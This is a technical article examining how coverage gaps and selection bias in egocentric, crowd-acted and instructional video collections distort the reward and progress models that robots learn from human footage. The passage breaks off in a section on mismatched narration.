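# Coverage and selection biases in the human activity videos used to learn rewards

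## How videos of people become reward functions

A reward function scores a robot's behaviour, high when it serves the task and low when it does not. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives these scores and adjusts its policy (the mapping from sensor readings to motor commands) to increase the total. Engineers have usually written reward functions by hand, but newer methods learn them from videos of people doing ordinary things, such as opening a drawer. Most of that footage comes from a few public collections, so anything missing from them is also missing from the data used to learn the reward function.

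Writing the reward rule by hand is easiest in a simulator, where a programmer can read off the angle of a microwave door and reward the robot for every degree it opens. In a real kitchen, only camera images are available. One alternative is to reward the robot once, when it succeeds. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that such a signal cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that undoes earlier work. In a simulated kitchen, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, found that success-only reward solved none of their tasks, while a step-by-step reward learned from human video reached a 40% success rate overall.

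Human video is attractive because robot data is expensive to collect. Someone has to own the robot, steer it through each demonstration and reset the scene. Videos of people already exist in quantity, but *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that they contain no robot action commands and that images alone do not determine the forces a task needs. A robot therefore cannot simply replay a video. A reward function avoids this problem because it only has to judge images, and the robot finds its own movements through practice. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026), a robot arm received ten steered demonstrations of opening a microwave, then made 100 practice attempts scored by a reward learned from human video. Its success rate rose from 45% to an average of 76.7%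 over three training runs, after little more than an hour of practice per run.

### Reward, progress and value

A reward model is a learned function that scores observed behaviour by how well it serves a given task or goal. The goal may be specified by a sentence, a photograph of the finished state or a demonstration video. A progress model is a reward model that estimates the fraction of the task completed, usually as a number from 0 to 1.

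A value function gives the expected future reward from a given state. Many video methods assume a reward of −1 for every frame until the goal appears. If k frames remain and each frame counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is slightly below 1, the value is −(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), or −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ close to 1, this is roughly −k, or minus the number of frames left.

Progress and value, computed this way, both depend only on time, but they score slow people differently. The middle frames of a four-second clip and a forty-second clip both get a progress of 0.5, although the frame from the longer clip gets a much lower value because it has ten times as much time left. With either quantity, the robot's reward for a single step is the increase from one image to the next.

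Elapsed time in a video is a proxy for progress on the task. Zhang and colleagues stress that a single image cannot show this progress, which depends on the goal and on what happened earlier. A half-open drawer, for example, could be halfway through being opened or closed.

### The training recipes

The most direct method trains a network to output t/T for frame t of a clip with T frames. This is a time-derived label because it comes from the frame's position, not from anyone's judgment of what happened. *Look Ma, No Hands!* (Chang, Prakash and Gupta, 2023) trains a single-image predictor of this kind on 348 clips of people opening drawers, 419 of cupboards and 261 of fridges. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative version. It draws a starting frame i, a later frame j and a goal frame g from one video and sets the target to (j − i)/(g − i). The network outputs a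 bell curve around its estimate to represent uncertainty. *PROGRESSOR* also swaps in frames from unrelated videos as negative examples, which should score low, and gives them a target of −1. These frames show a different scene, not a failed attempt at the same task.

VIP, the method of Ma and colleagues, learns temporal distance to a goal frame. It treats the last frame of a stretch of video as the goal and trains an encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers) so that the distance between two encoded images reflects the number of frames between them. The user later supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the robot receives reward whenever its camera image moves closer to the photograph, as measured by the encoder. During training, any frame can serve as the goal, even one showing a hand over a half-chopped onion, because any stretch of a video counts as a valid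 video.

DVD, which Chen, Nair and Finn introduced in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-the-Wild" Human Videos* (2021), trains a classifier to decide whether two videos show the same task, without using time as a training signal. The classifier then compares the robot's own video with a human demonstration, and the probability of a match is the reward. This method needs a task label for every training clip. In *Rank2Reward* (2024), Yang, Tjia and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers can establish what the robot should do, but argue that their scores give little guidance while the robot is carrying out the task.

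Yang and colleagues' own method ranks frames. A network assigns each frame s a score u(s), and training raises the probability that the later of two frames ranks higher, exp u(later) / (exp u(later) + exp u(earlier)). Only the order of the frames matters, so slow and fast stretches count alike. The method explicitly assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and move steadily towards the goal. Because the network is trained only on good demonstrations, it can give absurdly high scores to situations they don't include. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second network that separates demonstration frames from the robot's own and lowers the reward for unfamiliar frames. They also tried the approach on 20,000 segments of everyday human video, using each segment's last frame as its goal. For four randomly chosen test segments, the reward rose towards the true goal but not towards a goal taken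 from elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the trial produced only reward curves and no robot learned from them.

Verghese and Atkeson argue against learning rewards from temporal distance because people pause and interrupt one task to do another. If someone opening a microwave pauses for three seconds in a video of 30 frames per second, every frame before the pause appears 90 frames further from the goal, even though the door and hand are in the same positions as they would be without the pause. Their alternative predicts how points on the relevant object will move in the next frame, then rewards the robot according to how well the observed motion matches the prediction. A pause then distorts the reward only for the steps in which it occurs. The method still depends partly on time, because the predictor takes t/T as an input, and it needs a separate model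 for each task.

The methods that use time treat later frames as closer to completion, whatever the frames show. If the person in the clip drops the cup, the last frame still gets a progress label of 1.

### The models and their footage

Three collections supply nearly all the human video in this work. Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS are egocentric, meaning the person acting wears the camera, usually on the head. Something-Something is crowd-acted, meaning paid contributors filmed themselves performing a short scripted action. None of the models below relies on the other main kind of human activity footage, instructional video, which is made to teach viewers a task and is usually narrated and edited.

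The table includes R3M (Nair and colleagues, 2022), although it only encodes images and has no reward of its own. Later researchers often use distances in its encoding as a reward for comparison. LIV (2023) handles goals given in words as well as pictures. Alakuijala and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2023), estimate how far an image is from a goal. For DVD, LIV and the Alakuijala rewards, the table gives the training video that researchers commonly report. Those three entries have weaker support than the rest and need checking against the original papers.

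| Model | What it provides | Human video used in training |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | Image representation only | Ego4D, with text descriptions; 4.3 million frames from 72,000 clips |
| VIP | Distance to a goal image | The same Ego4D frames, without the text |
| LIV | Closeness to a goal in words or pictures | EPIC-KITCHENS (commonly reported) |
| DVD | Probability that two videos show the same task | Something-Something, plus some robot video (commonly reported) |
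| Alakuijala and colleagues' rewards | Distance to a goal image | Something-Something (commonly reported) |
| PROGRESSOR | Progress between a start image and a goal image | EPIC-KITCHENS sequences P01 to P07; about 1.29 million frames |
| Motion-prediction reward | Agreement between predicted and observed object motion | Clips from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS whose labels match the task |

The frame and clip counts for R3M and VIP come from Ayalew and colleagues. Ma and colleagues copied R3M's footage, network type and training settings for VIP, so comparing the two models' performance helps evaluate the training objective but is of very little use for judging the effect of the video. PROGRESSOR's entry has over a million frames, but they come from only seven people, because the P number in EPIC-KITCHENS identifies the participant.

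Some recent general-purpose reward models have moved to robot video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, assembled 1,059,370 training trajectories (recorded attempts paired with a task description). EPIC-KITCHENS supplied 37,030 of these, or 3.5%, and sets that pair human and robot recordings supplied another 35,902. They report that RoboReward, another 2026 model, uses about 45,000 trajectories from two collections of robot recordings. Human footage can still be useful, since Liang and colleagues found that training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone helped a model predict rewards for robots. They tentatively attribute this to its varied and cluttered backgrounds. EgoDex, another set of human recordings, gave no such benefit. ROBOMETER also keeps the t/T label for successful demonstrations, so switching from human to robot video does not remove the assumptions built into labeling progress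 by elapsed time.

### Coverage bias and selection bias

Coverage bias means that a collection has few or no examples of some activities, places, people or outcomes. Someone who studied breakfast only by visiting one town's cafés would not learn what people eat elsewhere. The remedy is to collect examples of what is missing, which is laborious.

A video collection has selection bias when an event's chance of being included depends on something the model is meant to learn, such as whether the attempt succeeded. For example, home bakers rarely photograph sunken cakes, so a recipe looks easy in the photographs they post online. Another million posted photographs would not help, because bakers would leave out most failures from those too.

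Coverage gaps and selection bias can overlap. A collection without failed attempts has a coverage gap, and if those attempts were left out because they failed, it also has selection bias. The distinction matters because broader recruitment can fix a coverage gap without fixing selection bias. A later section covers the mathematical effect of selected footage on a learned reward.

### Where footage drops out

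Between a person doing something and a model training on it, there are five points at which footage can disappear.

1. **Recruitment.** Organisers decide whom to approach, and only some of those people agree. Homes, bodies and ways of working that never come before a camera leave a coverage gap, and no later processing can fill it.

2. **The choice of what to record.** A participant who controls the camera can switch it on for cooking and off for a quarrel. If they also start again after burning the onions, the recording depends on the outcome, and selection bias has entered before any researcher handles the file.

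3. **Editing and filtering.** Some removals have nothing to do with the behaviour on screen. Liang and colleagues had trouble downloading all of EPIC-KITCHENS and used a subset that someone had already uploaded elsewhere. Other removals go straight to the outcome. When preparing a set of simulated robot demonstrations, the same team discarded those that failed on replay, though they then generated failures separately to put some back. Verghese and Atkeson describe large human video datasets as generally containing only successful demonstrations.

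4. **The cutting of clips.** A time-derived label is only as good as the start and end marks. If a clip ends early, a door that is still half shut gets a progress of 1; if it ends late, the finished task gets less than 1 and idle footage gets the top score. Liang and colleagues checked ten trajectories from each source by hand and typically placed the real end of the task at 80 to 95% of the recorded length. They judged the end times and descriptions in EPIC-KITCHENS too noisy for progress labels altogether, and used that footage only for comparisons between trajectories. Verghese and Atkeson met the same trouble with clip boundaries and trimmed away stretches in which the relevant object was out of sight.

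5. **Labelling.** Footage can survive every earlier step and still go unused because nobody gave it the right name. Verghese and Atkeson retrieve clips by matching task labels, so an unlabelled microwave opening contributes nothing, though they also had some success with a search method that could work without labels. Labels influence the tests as well. The pair chose opening a microwave and opening a cabinet for their simulated experiments because the two collections represent those tasks well, which leaves open how the method would fare on a task that people seldom film.

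## What egocentric collections show people doing

An egocentric collection shows what people did while the camera was on, which depends largely on the organisers' instructions about when to record. Participants in EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D, the two egocentric collections used for most of the reward models described above, received very different instructions. The collections from 2025 and 2026 are larger and show more paid work and less activity at home.

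### A camera that starts at the kitchen door

Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, asked 32 volunteers to record every visit to their own kitchen for three consecutive days, starting immediately before they entered and stopping only before they left. The volunteers were to be alone in the kitchen. This produced 55 hours of video. For *Rescaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2021), the team asked returning and new participants to record two to four days of typical kitchen activity, which brought the collection to 100 hours in 45 kitchens.

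The rule that volunteers record every kitchen visit is a fairly good defence against selection bias, because anyone who follows it cannot leave out a visit where they burned the onions. The footage therefore includes people searching for things, changing their minds and washing a few dishes while something cooks. But volunteers may not always follow the rule, and the files would not show that a visit had gone unrecorded.

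Actions in ordinary kitchen work also overlap, which complicates time-derived labels. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020) found in *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* that 9,495 of the 39,564 labelled actions in the first version, or 24%, overlapped with another action. If someone stirs a pan while reaching for the salt, the same frame might be 80% of the way through the stirring and 10% of the way through the reaching. A progress model needs the task description to determine which number to give.

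The 100-hour version has 89,977 labelled actions, which the team grouped into 97 verb classes. The papers show the frequency of each verb only in a bar chart, without counts. Users of the dataset commonly report that "take" and "put" are the most frequent verbs, followed by washing, opening and closing, but that ranking needs checking against the label files. According to the papers, the 86 rarest verbs account for 20% of the examples in the training portion, so the other 11 account for about 80%.

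The 2020 paper also reports a baseline that ignores the video and always predicts the most common class. On the first version's test videos from kitchens also seen in training, its verb prediction was correct 22.5% of the time, and the correct verb was among its top five predictions 69.9% of the time. Assuming those five were the most common verbs in training, they cover about 70% of the actions in those test videos.

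These figures are all counts of what participants said they did. Participants watched their own recordings and described the actions aloud. Damen and colleagues noticed that they mentioned opening things more often than closing them, because their attention had already moved to the next goal. For the later recordings, the team let participants pause the video while they spoke. In two equally long stretches narrated by the same person, the number of actions rose from 20 with the older method to 56 with pausing. The older method had missed actions such as closing a cupboard. The older videos kept their original narrations, so closing actions are probably still under-counted there. A search by task label, like Verghese and Atkeson's, would miss the closings that nobody mentioned.

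### Ego4D and the time-use survey

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) covers far more than kitchens, with 3,670 hours of video from homes, workplaces, leisure, errands and travel. The researchers wanted to include the situations that robots and augmented reality systems would encounter in daily life, so they consulted the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people how they spent their day.

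The organisers used the survey to help choose which activities to include, but not to set their proportions. They recruited people whose daily lives would together cover a good range of activities, then let each person choose what to record. Grauman and colleagues call this a compromise between directing the participants and giving them no guidance.

The guidance varied among the 14 teams that collected the video. The team in Bristol limited driving to 30 minutes and cooking to an hour and a half, while the team in Tokyo collected only cooking (90 hours) and handicrafts (51 hours). Meta's laboratories in Redmond contributed 400 hours from mock apartments and shops, about 11% of the total. These decisions make it hard to tell from the video how often people naturally do an activity.

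The 14 most common scenarios make up 70% of Ego4D, or about 2,570 hours. The remaining 1,100 hours or so cover the rest of a list of hundreds of scenarios. The paper shows each common scenario's share in a ring chart but doesn't give the numbers, so readers need the data itself to find out exactly how much cooking Ego4D contains.

Grauman and colleagues acknowledge two distortions in the activities they recorded. They collected much of the video during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it shows plenty of cooking, cleaning and crafts at home but few large public events. The camera batteries could not last all day, so the recordings tend to contain the more active parts of the day. EPIC-KITCHENS should be less prone to the second distortion, because its rule was that participants keep recording while they wait, for example for a kettle to boil. Robots also have to wait during some tasks, and a reward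 model trained on few examples of useful waiting may have little basis for scoring it.

Hours are also a poor guide to how many training examples an activity provides. Ego4D's annotators wrote a sentence each time the camera wearer did something, averaging 13.2 sentences per minute. They wrote 0.17 per minute for one video of a person watching television and 63.6 for one of a person harvesting crops, so an hour at each rate would give about 10 and 3,800 described events. If a model is trained on described clips, as R3M was, the mix of activities in its training data could therefore be very different from the one in the ring chart.

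### The move to paid work

The newer collections are mostly products of companies, and they vary a lot in how much they disclose about their contents.

| Collection | Hours | Setting | Published information on activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | Participants' own kitchens | Charts of verbs and objects, with a few totals |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life | Chart of scenarios; the top 14 make up 70% |
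| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Factories | Only the setting, in HubEgo-100K's comparison of datasets |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual labour | Only the type of work, in the same comparison |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 83% workplaces, 17% households | Hours for every task type and activity group |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | Laboratories and everyday settings | Six named tasks, plus a chart of activity categories |

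Build AI released Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K in 2025. The descriptions in the table are second-hand, from *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), and "manual labour" could mean many things. If a developer pooled all six collections and sampled by the hour, Egocentric-100K would supply about 80% of the video, Ego4D 3% and EPIC-KITCHENS less than 0.1%, assuming that the two Build AI releases do not overlap. Kitchens, which now dominate the training data, would barely appear in it. None of the reward models tabulated in the previous section was trained on the newer collections.

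For its HubEgo-100K collection, Hub Labs pays contributors to wear a phone on their heads and record a named task during their own work. It has released 10,124 hours of a planned 100,000. Amirian and colleagues at the company classify 82.6% of those hours as workplace footage. However, this includes trades that people carry out in homes, such as sewing at a home table or making repairs for a client, which account for 26.9% of all the hours. The other 17.4% comes from households, so about 44% of the footage was filmed in homes, and most of that shows trades rather than unpaid housework.

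The company also adjusted the mix after recording to stop any task type from dominating. As a result, many of the 56 task types in the published list cluster around two totals. Eleven have between 317 and 323 hours each, and another fourteen have between 68 and 70. Pet grooming salons have 318 hours, almost the same as restaurants, cafés and bars with 320. Amirian and colleagues state that the proportions do not reflect how often the tasks occur in the world.

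A vision-language model (a model that takes in images and produces text) assigned most of HubEgo-100K's activity labels, and no human reviewers audited them. Anyone can recompute the totals from the released tables, which is an advantage over a chart, but the recomputed totals would contain the same labelling errors. For comparison, the EPIC-KITCHENS team checked 300 random samples by hand and found errors in 3.3% of the verb classes and 6.0% of the noun classes, though this check could not find actions that nobody had mentioned.

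Labelling each episode with a single action can completely hide other activities in it. Many reward-learning experiments involve drawers and doors, but HubEgo-100K has only half an hour of footage under "Open & close". Each episode gets just one action label, and the median episode lasts 4.9 minutes, so a mechanic who opens a toolbox six times during a repair adds nothing to that total. The footage may contain thousands of openings, but the number cannot be estimated from the published table.

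The shift to workplaces may matter less than the settings suggest, because the same hand actions occur in many trades. "Wash & scrub" accounts for at least an hour in 19 of HubEgo-100K's 30 work categories. A model might learn what scrubbing looks like in a car wash and apply it to a bath. The goal would be harder to transfer, because a progress model treats the point where a person stops as the finished state, and a commercial cleaner and a householder may stop at different points.

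Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) built *EgoVerse* for robot learning and limited it to tasks that a typical two-armed mobile robot could feasibly do. They object that Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS often include tasks beyond current robots. EgoVerse has 1,965 tasks. Participating laboratories recorded six shared tasks, including folding a T-shirt and sorting utensils, while industry partners recorded more than 1,500 open-ended everyday tasks and kept only the segments with a lot of manipulation.

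This restriction sensibly saves effort when the goal is to teach a robot to copy movements. A reward model, however, is most useful for tasks that the robot cannot do yet and must practise. The restriction does little harm if "feasible" means what the robot's arms and hands can physically do, but it would do more if the organisers judged feasibility by what robots have already learned.

One of the six shared tasks also shows why an activity's name is not enough to judge whether footage suits a progress model. Participants pick up an object, place it in a container, tip it out and repeat this for 40 seconds. If a developer applied the t/T label to the whole recording, labelled progress would rise steadily from 0 to 1 while the container filled and emptied several times, so the same picture of a full container would get a low score early in the clip and a high one near the end. Developers could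 fix this by cutting the recording into single placements, if they knew to do so.

### Calculating coverage from published hours

HubEgo-100K publishes the numbers needed to calculate coverage. Its labelling model sorted the footage into 18 skill groups. The share of group i is pᵢ = hᵢ/H, where hᵢ is the group's hours and H is the total, 10,124 hours. Food preparation and cooking has 507 hours, so its share is 5.0%.

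The effective number of groups is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₈²). It would be 18 if all the groups had equal shares of the footage and 1 if one group had all of it. Squaring the shares gives large groups most of the weight, as the last column shows.

| Skill group | Hours | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use and technical manipulation | 1,797 | 17.7% | 0.0315 |
| Clothing and laundry | 1,502 | 14.8% | 0.0220 |
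| Construction and building | 1,282 | 12.7% | 0.0160 |
| Cleaning and sanitation | 1,166 | 11.5% | 0.0133 |
| Food preparation and cooking | 507 | 5.0% | 0.0025 |
| Organisation and tidying | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0001 |
| Dish handling | 60 | 0.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Home appliance interaction | 34 | 0.3% | below 0.0001 |
| The other ten groups | 3,676 | 36.3% | 0.0209 |
| **Total** | **10,124** | **100%** | **0.1064** |

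The effective number is 1/0.1064 = 9.4, which matches the figure Amirian and colleagues report. The hours are about as concentrated as they would be if divided equally among nine or ten groups.

The effective number is a useful measure of concentration but a weak test for gaps. Six of the 18 groups, including dish handling, tidying and home appliances, each have less than 1% of the hours. Deleting all six would reduce the effective number only from 9.4 to 8.7, although a developer of household robots would notice the loss immediately.

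Group names can also mislead. Much of "Clothing and laundry" is probably sewing, since the collection has 1,017 hours under "Sew & thread" and only 193 under "Fold & unfold". A high share for the group is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen anyone fold a shirt.

The same formula can give an upper limit when only partial figures are available for a collection. For Ego4D, the most even distribution consistent with the paper would give each of the 14 leading scenarios 5% and spread the other 30% very thinly. The sum of squares would then be just over 14 × 0.05² = 0.035, so the effective number of scenarios must be below 29, although the list contains hundreds. In the EPIC-KITCHENS test videos discussed earlier, the most common verb accounts for 22.5% and the five most common together for 69.9%, which puts the limit at about nine effective verbs out of 94. These limits cannot be used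 to rank the collections, because each collection divides activity into different units. A scenario such as carpentry contains dozens of actions, and Ego4D would look more diverse if its organisers had used finer categories, or less diverse if they had used coarser ones.

### Against time use, and against what people want

Checking whether the large groups are the right ones requires an outside reference, such as the proportion of time people really spend on each activity, because an effective number does not measure this. Dividing a group's share of the collection (p) by its share in the American Time Use Survey (q) gives its over- or under-representation. A ratio of 2 means the group's share of the collection is twice its share in the survey, and 0 means the activity is missing from the collection.

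The survey figures here are rounded headline averages for recent years and need checking against the survey's tables. On an average day, Americans aged 15 and over spend roughly 0.6 hours preparing food and clearing up afterwards. They are awake for about 15 hours, so these tasks take up about 4% of their waking time. If all the video in EPIC-KITCHENS counted as food preparation and clearing up, the ratio of these tasks' share of the video to their share of waking time would be around 1/0.04, or 25.

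The survey also allows a rough check on the kitchen-door rule. The first 32 EPIC-KITCHENS participants recorded an average of 1.7 hours each over at least three days, or at most 34 minutes a day, which is close to the American average of 36 minutes. The participants lived mainly in Britain, Canada and Italy, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but there is no sign that they left out most of their kitchen time.

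Whether food is over-represented in HubEgo-100K depends on which hours of the day it is compared with. Food preparation and dish handling make up 5.6% of the dataset's hours and 4% of Americans' waking time, a ratio of 1.4, so they look over-represented. But HubEgo-100K mostly excludes leisure, so a fairer comparison might use only the time Americans spend on housework and paid work, about 5.5 hours a day. Food tasks take up 11% of that time, which lowers the ratio to 0.5.

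The more serious mismatch, which neither ratio accounts for, is that the survey counts a restaurant cook's shift as work, whereas HubEgo-100K counts it as food preparation. None of the collection's 56 task types is cooking at home, so the ratio for home cooking, which is what the survey's 0.6 hours measures, is probably close to 0. A published ratio of this kind is therefore of little value without a list of the activities counted on each side.

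Ego4D would be the most interesting collection to test in this way, because its organisers started from the survey. The paper doesn't give each scenario's share of the collection, so the test would require going through the labels of individual videos.

Time use may not be the best target, because people spend many hours on things they would not want to hand over to a machine. BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities for testing robots, started from a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them. In the commonly reported results, cleaning and other tedious chores rank near the top and games near the bottom, but the exact rankings need checking against the original paper.

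By that standard, some of Ego4D's footage is of limited use for household robots. Five of its sites asked participants to take part in social activities, such as playing games, for research on conversation. HubEgo-100K has 1,166 hours of cleaning and sanitation, but its task list shows that much of this is work in commercial premises or occasional jobs, such as deep-cleaning a sofa. The four task types in its "Daily chores" category (making the bed, sweeping floors, taking out the rubbish and feeding pets) total 11.3 hours, or about 0.1% of the collection.

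## Staged clips and teaching videos

Some actions take only a few seconds a day and seldom turn up in recordings of daily life. A researcher who needs hundreds of examples can pay people to perform them, or collect videos that others made to teach a skill. In both cases the person on screen acts for an organiser who set the task or for an audience. This makes the action easier to recognise but gives a reward model less evidence of why anyone would want it done.

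### Sentence templates

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, film the clips in Something-Something (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017, *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*). For each clip, a worker picks a sentence template such as "Dropping something into something", chooses the objects, films the action for two to six seconds and types in the objects' names. Software checks the clip's length and rejects duplicates, and a human operator checks that the clip is correct.

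The first release has 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers, about 121 hours in total, spread over 174 templates. A later release keeps the same number of templates and is commonly reported to have about 220,000 clips, but both figures need checking against its documentation.

Letting workers choose the objects keeps out absurd combinations of action and object. Goyal and colleagues point out that no collection could cover every pairing, and that some, such as pouring paper from a cup, almost never occur. But workers tend to use whatever is within reach, and pens, cups, paper, books and bottles are among the most common objects.

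The organisers chose the actions to teach a model about the physical world and did not require them to be useful at home. Few people would ask a household robot to push something from left to right, and several templates involve only turning the camera. Goyal and colleagues compare the difficulty to "teaching a one-year-old child". The list also includes failed and pretended actions, which a later section covers.

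### Scripts acted at home

Charades clips are longer and contain several actions. In *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) could not find the footage of dull household activity they wanted online. When they searched YouTube for people opening a refrigerator or drinking from a cup, they mostly found entertaining, untypical videos, because people have little reason to upload ordinary ones.

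Mechanical Turk workers therefore invented the activities as well as acting them out. Each writer was given one type of room, five random objects and five random actions, and wrote a short paragraph about something commonplace using two of the objects and two of the actions. Other workers filmed themselves at home acting out the paragraph in about 30 seconds. Another worker then watched each video and had to pick its script from several, so a realistic performance that was hard to recognise could fail the check.

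The resulting dataset has 9,848 videos by 267 people, with 157 action classes and an average of 6.8 actions per video. No worker would take the filming job until the pay reached $3 a video. The team then lowered the base pay to $1 by adding bonuses, including one for every fifteenth video, which more than doubled the output per worker. The average contributor made 37 videos, and people who act that often probably get quicker and less hesitant.

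Sigurdsson and colleagues object that films are too exciting to represent daily life, yet they drew the Charades vocabulary of 40 objects and 30 actions from 549 film scripts. They chose generic words, so this may have done little harm. A bigger problem is their claim that the order of actions in Charades reflects human behaviour because its writers imagined realistic scenes. In Charades, people who open a window tend to look out of it next. A writer might plausibly script that, but someone airing a smoky kitchen would probably walk away.

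*Charades-Ego* (Sigurdsson, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adds the actor's own viewpoint by having 112 people perform each script twice, once in front of a camera and once with a camera at their forehead. This produced 34.4 hours from each viewpoint, using the same 157 classes. *Actor and Observer* (2018) explains that the actors were to do everything the same way both times. Because one video in each pair is a repeat performance, it is likely to lack the hesitation of a first attempt, such as uncertainty about where to find the broom.

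Actors could build a head mount or hold the camera to their forehead with one hand and work with the other. Even with a 50-cent bonus for using a mount, only a little over 60% of the submitted videos show two-handed activity. Someone who unscrews a jar with one hand moves very differently from someone who uses two, and a model that compares movements might learn the awkward one-handed motion.

Damen and colleagues, who built EPIC-KITCHENS, examined the footage, consulted its main author and estimated that only around 70% of the clips labelled first-person truly are. Their comparison of datasets therefore lists 2,751 videos, exactly 70% of the 3,930 clips in the first-person half of the release. The estimate is informal, but a developer who assumes that every clip shows the wearer's hands could be wrong about nearly a third of them.

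### Recording sessions with set tasks

*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger and more closely controlled. It contains 829 hours of video of people wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset while they do 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces, dealing cards and folding laundry. The headset tracks every finger joint during recording. The dataset has 338,000 demonstrations, an average of about 1,740 per task, and the average demonstration lasts under nine seconds.

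The collectors worked in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes and paused the recording between demonstrations, resetting the task during the pause if needed. Someone who unscrews a bottle cap 50 times also screws it back on 49 times, but the demonstrations used to train a model on that task show only the unscrewing.

Hoque and colleagues avoided many resets by pairing tasks that undo each other. For example, a collector connects a charger to a device in one demonstration and removes it in the next. A progress model should then give an image of the connected charger a score of 1 under the first instruction and 0 under the second. These pairs are valuable because the table and objects stay the same, so the model cannot predict the score from the scene alone. However, the recordings lack the reasons people have for these actions at home, where they charge a phone because the battery is low and unplug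 it when they want to leave.

Hoque and colleagues call this type of data passively scalable because people may one day wear such headsets during ordinary life. EgoDex's collectors, however, performed set tasks in dedicated sessions. The EgoDex team acknowledges that the dataset covers a narrow range of scenes, which may help explain why ROBOMETER's builders saw no benefit from training on it. The EgoDex team suggests using image-generating models to vary the backgrounds. This could make a table appear to be in another room, but the person clearing it would still be performing an assigned task.

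Participants in EGTEA Gaze+ had more freedom within each task. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), the 32 participants, all recruited from Georgia Tech, cooked in one kitchen on the campus while wearing eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. They used seven recipes in total. Each participant spent a few minutes exploring the kitchen and going through the recipe before recording, then moved about freely while cooking.

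The collection has 28 hours of video in 86 recordings, so each lasts about 20 minutes, long enough to show how one step leads to another. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) contrasts these set recipes with EPIC-KITCHENS, where participants formed their own goals. A set recipe largely excludes parts of cooking such as choosing what to make, or discovering that the cream has gone off and making something else. Participants could also use the preparation period to find the pans before the camera started.

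### Videos made to teach

Instructional videos are unscripted, and the people in them usually do make the dish or change the tyre. In their comparison of datasets, Damen and colleagues class YouCook2, a set of online cooking videos, as unscripted footage from people's own surroundings. Selection bias comes from the how-to sites that suggest the tasks, the people who decide which tasks are worth explaining, and the search engine that ranks the results.

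| Collection | Videos | Hours | Tasks | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | About 1.2 million | About 134,000 | About 23,600 | wikiHow articles about physical tasks |
| COIN | 11,827 | 476 | 180 | How-to sites; tasks in 12 domains |
| CrossTask | About 4,700 | 376 | 83 | wikiHow, with labelled steps for 18 tasks |
| YouCook2 | 2,000 | 176 | 89 | Recipes |

Damen and colleagues report how many videos and recipes YouCook2 contains. The other figures in the table, and the details below about HowTo100M, COIN and CrossTask, are commonly reported but need checking against the original papers.

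Miech and colleagues built HowTo100M in 2019 by taking task titles from wikiHow, a site of step-by-step guides. They removed subjects such as relationships and finance, dropped tasks without a physical action, and searched YouTube for the rest. They kept only highly ranked results with English subtitles and discarded videos with fewer than 100 views, which would exclude even a clear demonstration if few people had watched it.

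About 40% of the videos belong to wikiHow's "Food and Entertaining" category, and adding home and garden, hobbies and crafts brings the share to over 80%. In CrossTask, 14 of the 18 tasks with labelled steps are food or drink, including pancakes, lemonade and Irish coffee. COIN's tasks are spread more deliberately over domains such as vehicles, gadgets and housework, but each still needs a teaching video to be included. This tends to exclude tasks that few people need a video to learn, such as putting a plate in a cupboard, which a household robot might have to do several times a day.

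Editing also changes how long each part of a task appears to take. Suppose a cake needs 15 minutes of mixing, 40 minutes in the oven and 5 minutes of decorating. It goes into the oven 25% of the way through the task and comes out 92% of the way through. In a five-minute video, the cake might go in after 3 minutes 30 seconds and come out 3 seconds later. A progress label based on video time would then rise only from 0.70 to 0.71 during baking. A value function based on the time remaining in the video would put the cake 90 seconds from completion when it enters the oven, although it needs another 45 minutes. A robot that correctly waits 40 minutes for the cake to bake would receive almost no reward for doing so.

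Searching and repetition are just as easy to cut from a teaching video. In one EPIC-KITCHENS transcript, a participant cuts an onion, peels some of it, puts the peel in the bin, peels some more and returns to the bin within 40 seconds. A presenter would more likely peel the onion in advance or show the knife technique once. People learning from the video lose nothing by this, but a progress model also has to score the second trip to the bin.

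Presenters also add material outside the steps of the task. COIN's annotators marked 46,354 steps averaging 14.9 seconds, or about 192 hours in total, which is 40% of the collection. The other 60% shows no labelled step and can include greetings, lists of ingredients and shots of the result. If a developer applied the t/T label to a whole video, the frames with the highest scores might show the presenter asking viewers to subscribe.

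### When the words don't match the picture

The presenter's narration in an instructional video can serve as labels without manual annotation, but it may not match what is on screen. HowTo100M contains about 136 million short clips with text, made by cutting videos where each subtitle begins and ends. In such a clip, a cook may say "add the eggs" while still showing the flour, or talk about a grandmother's recipe while stirring.

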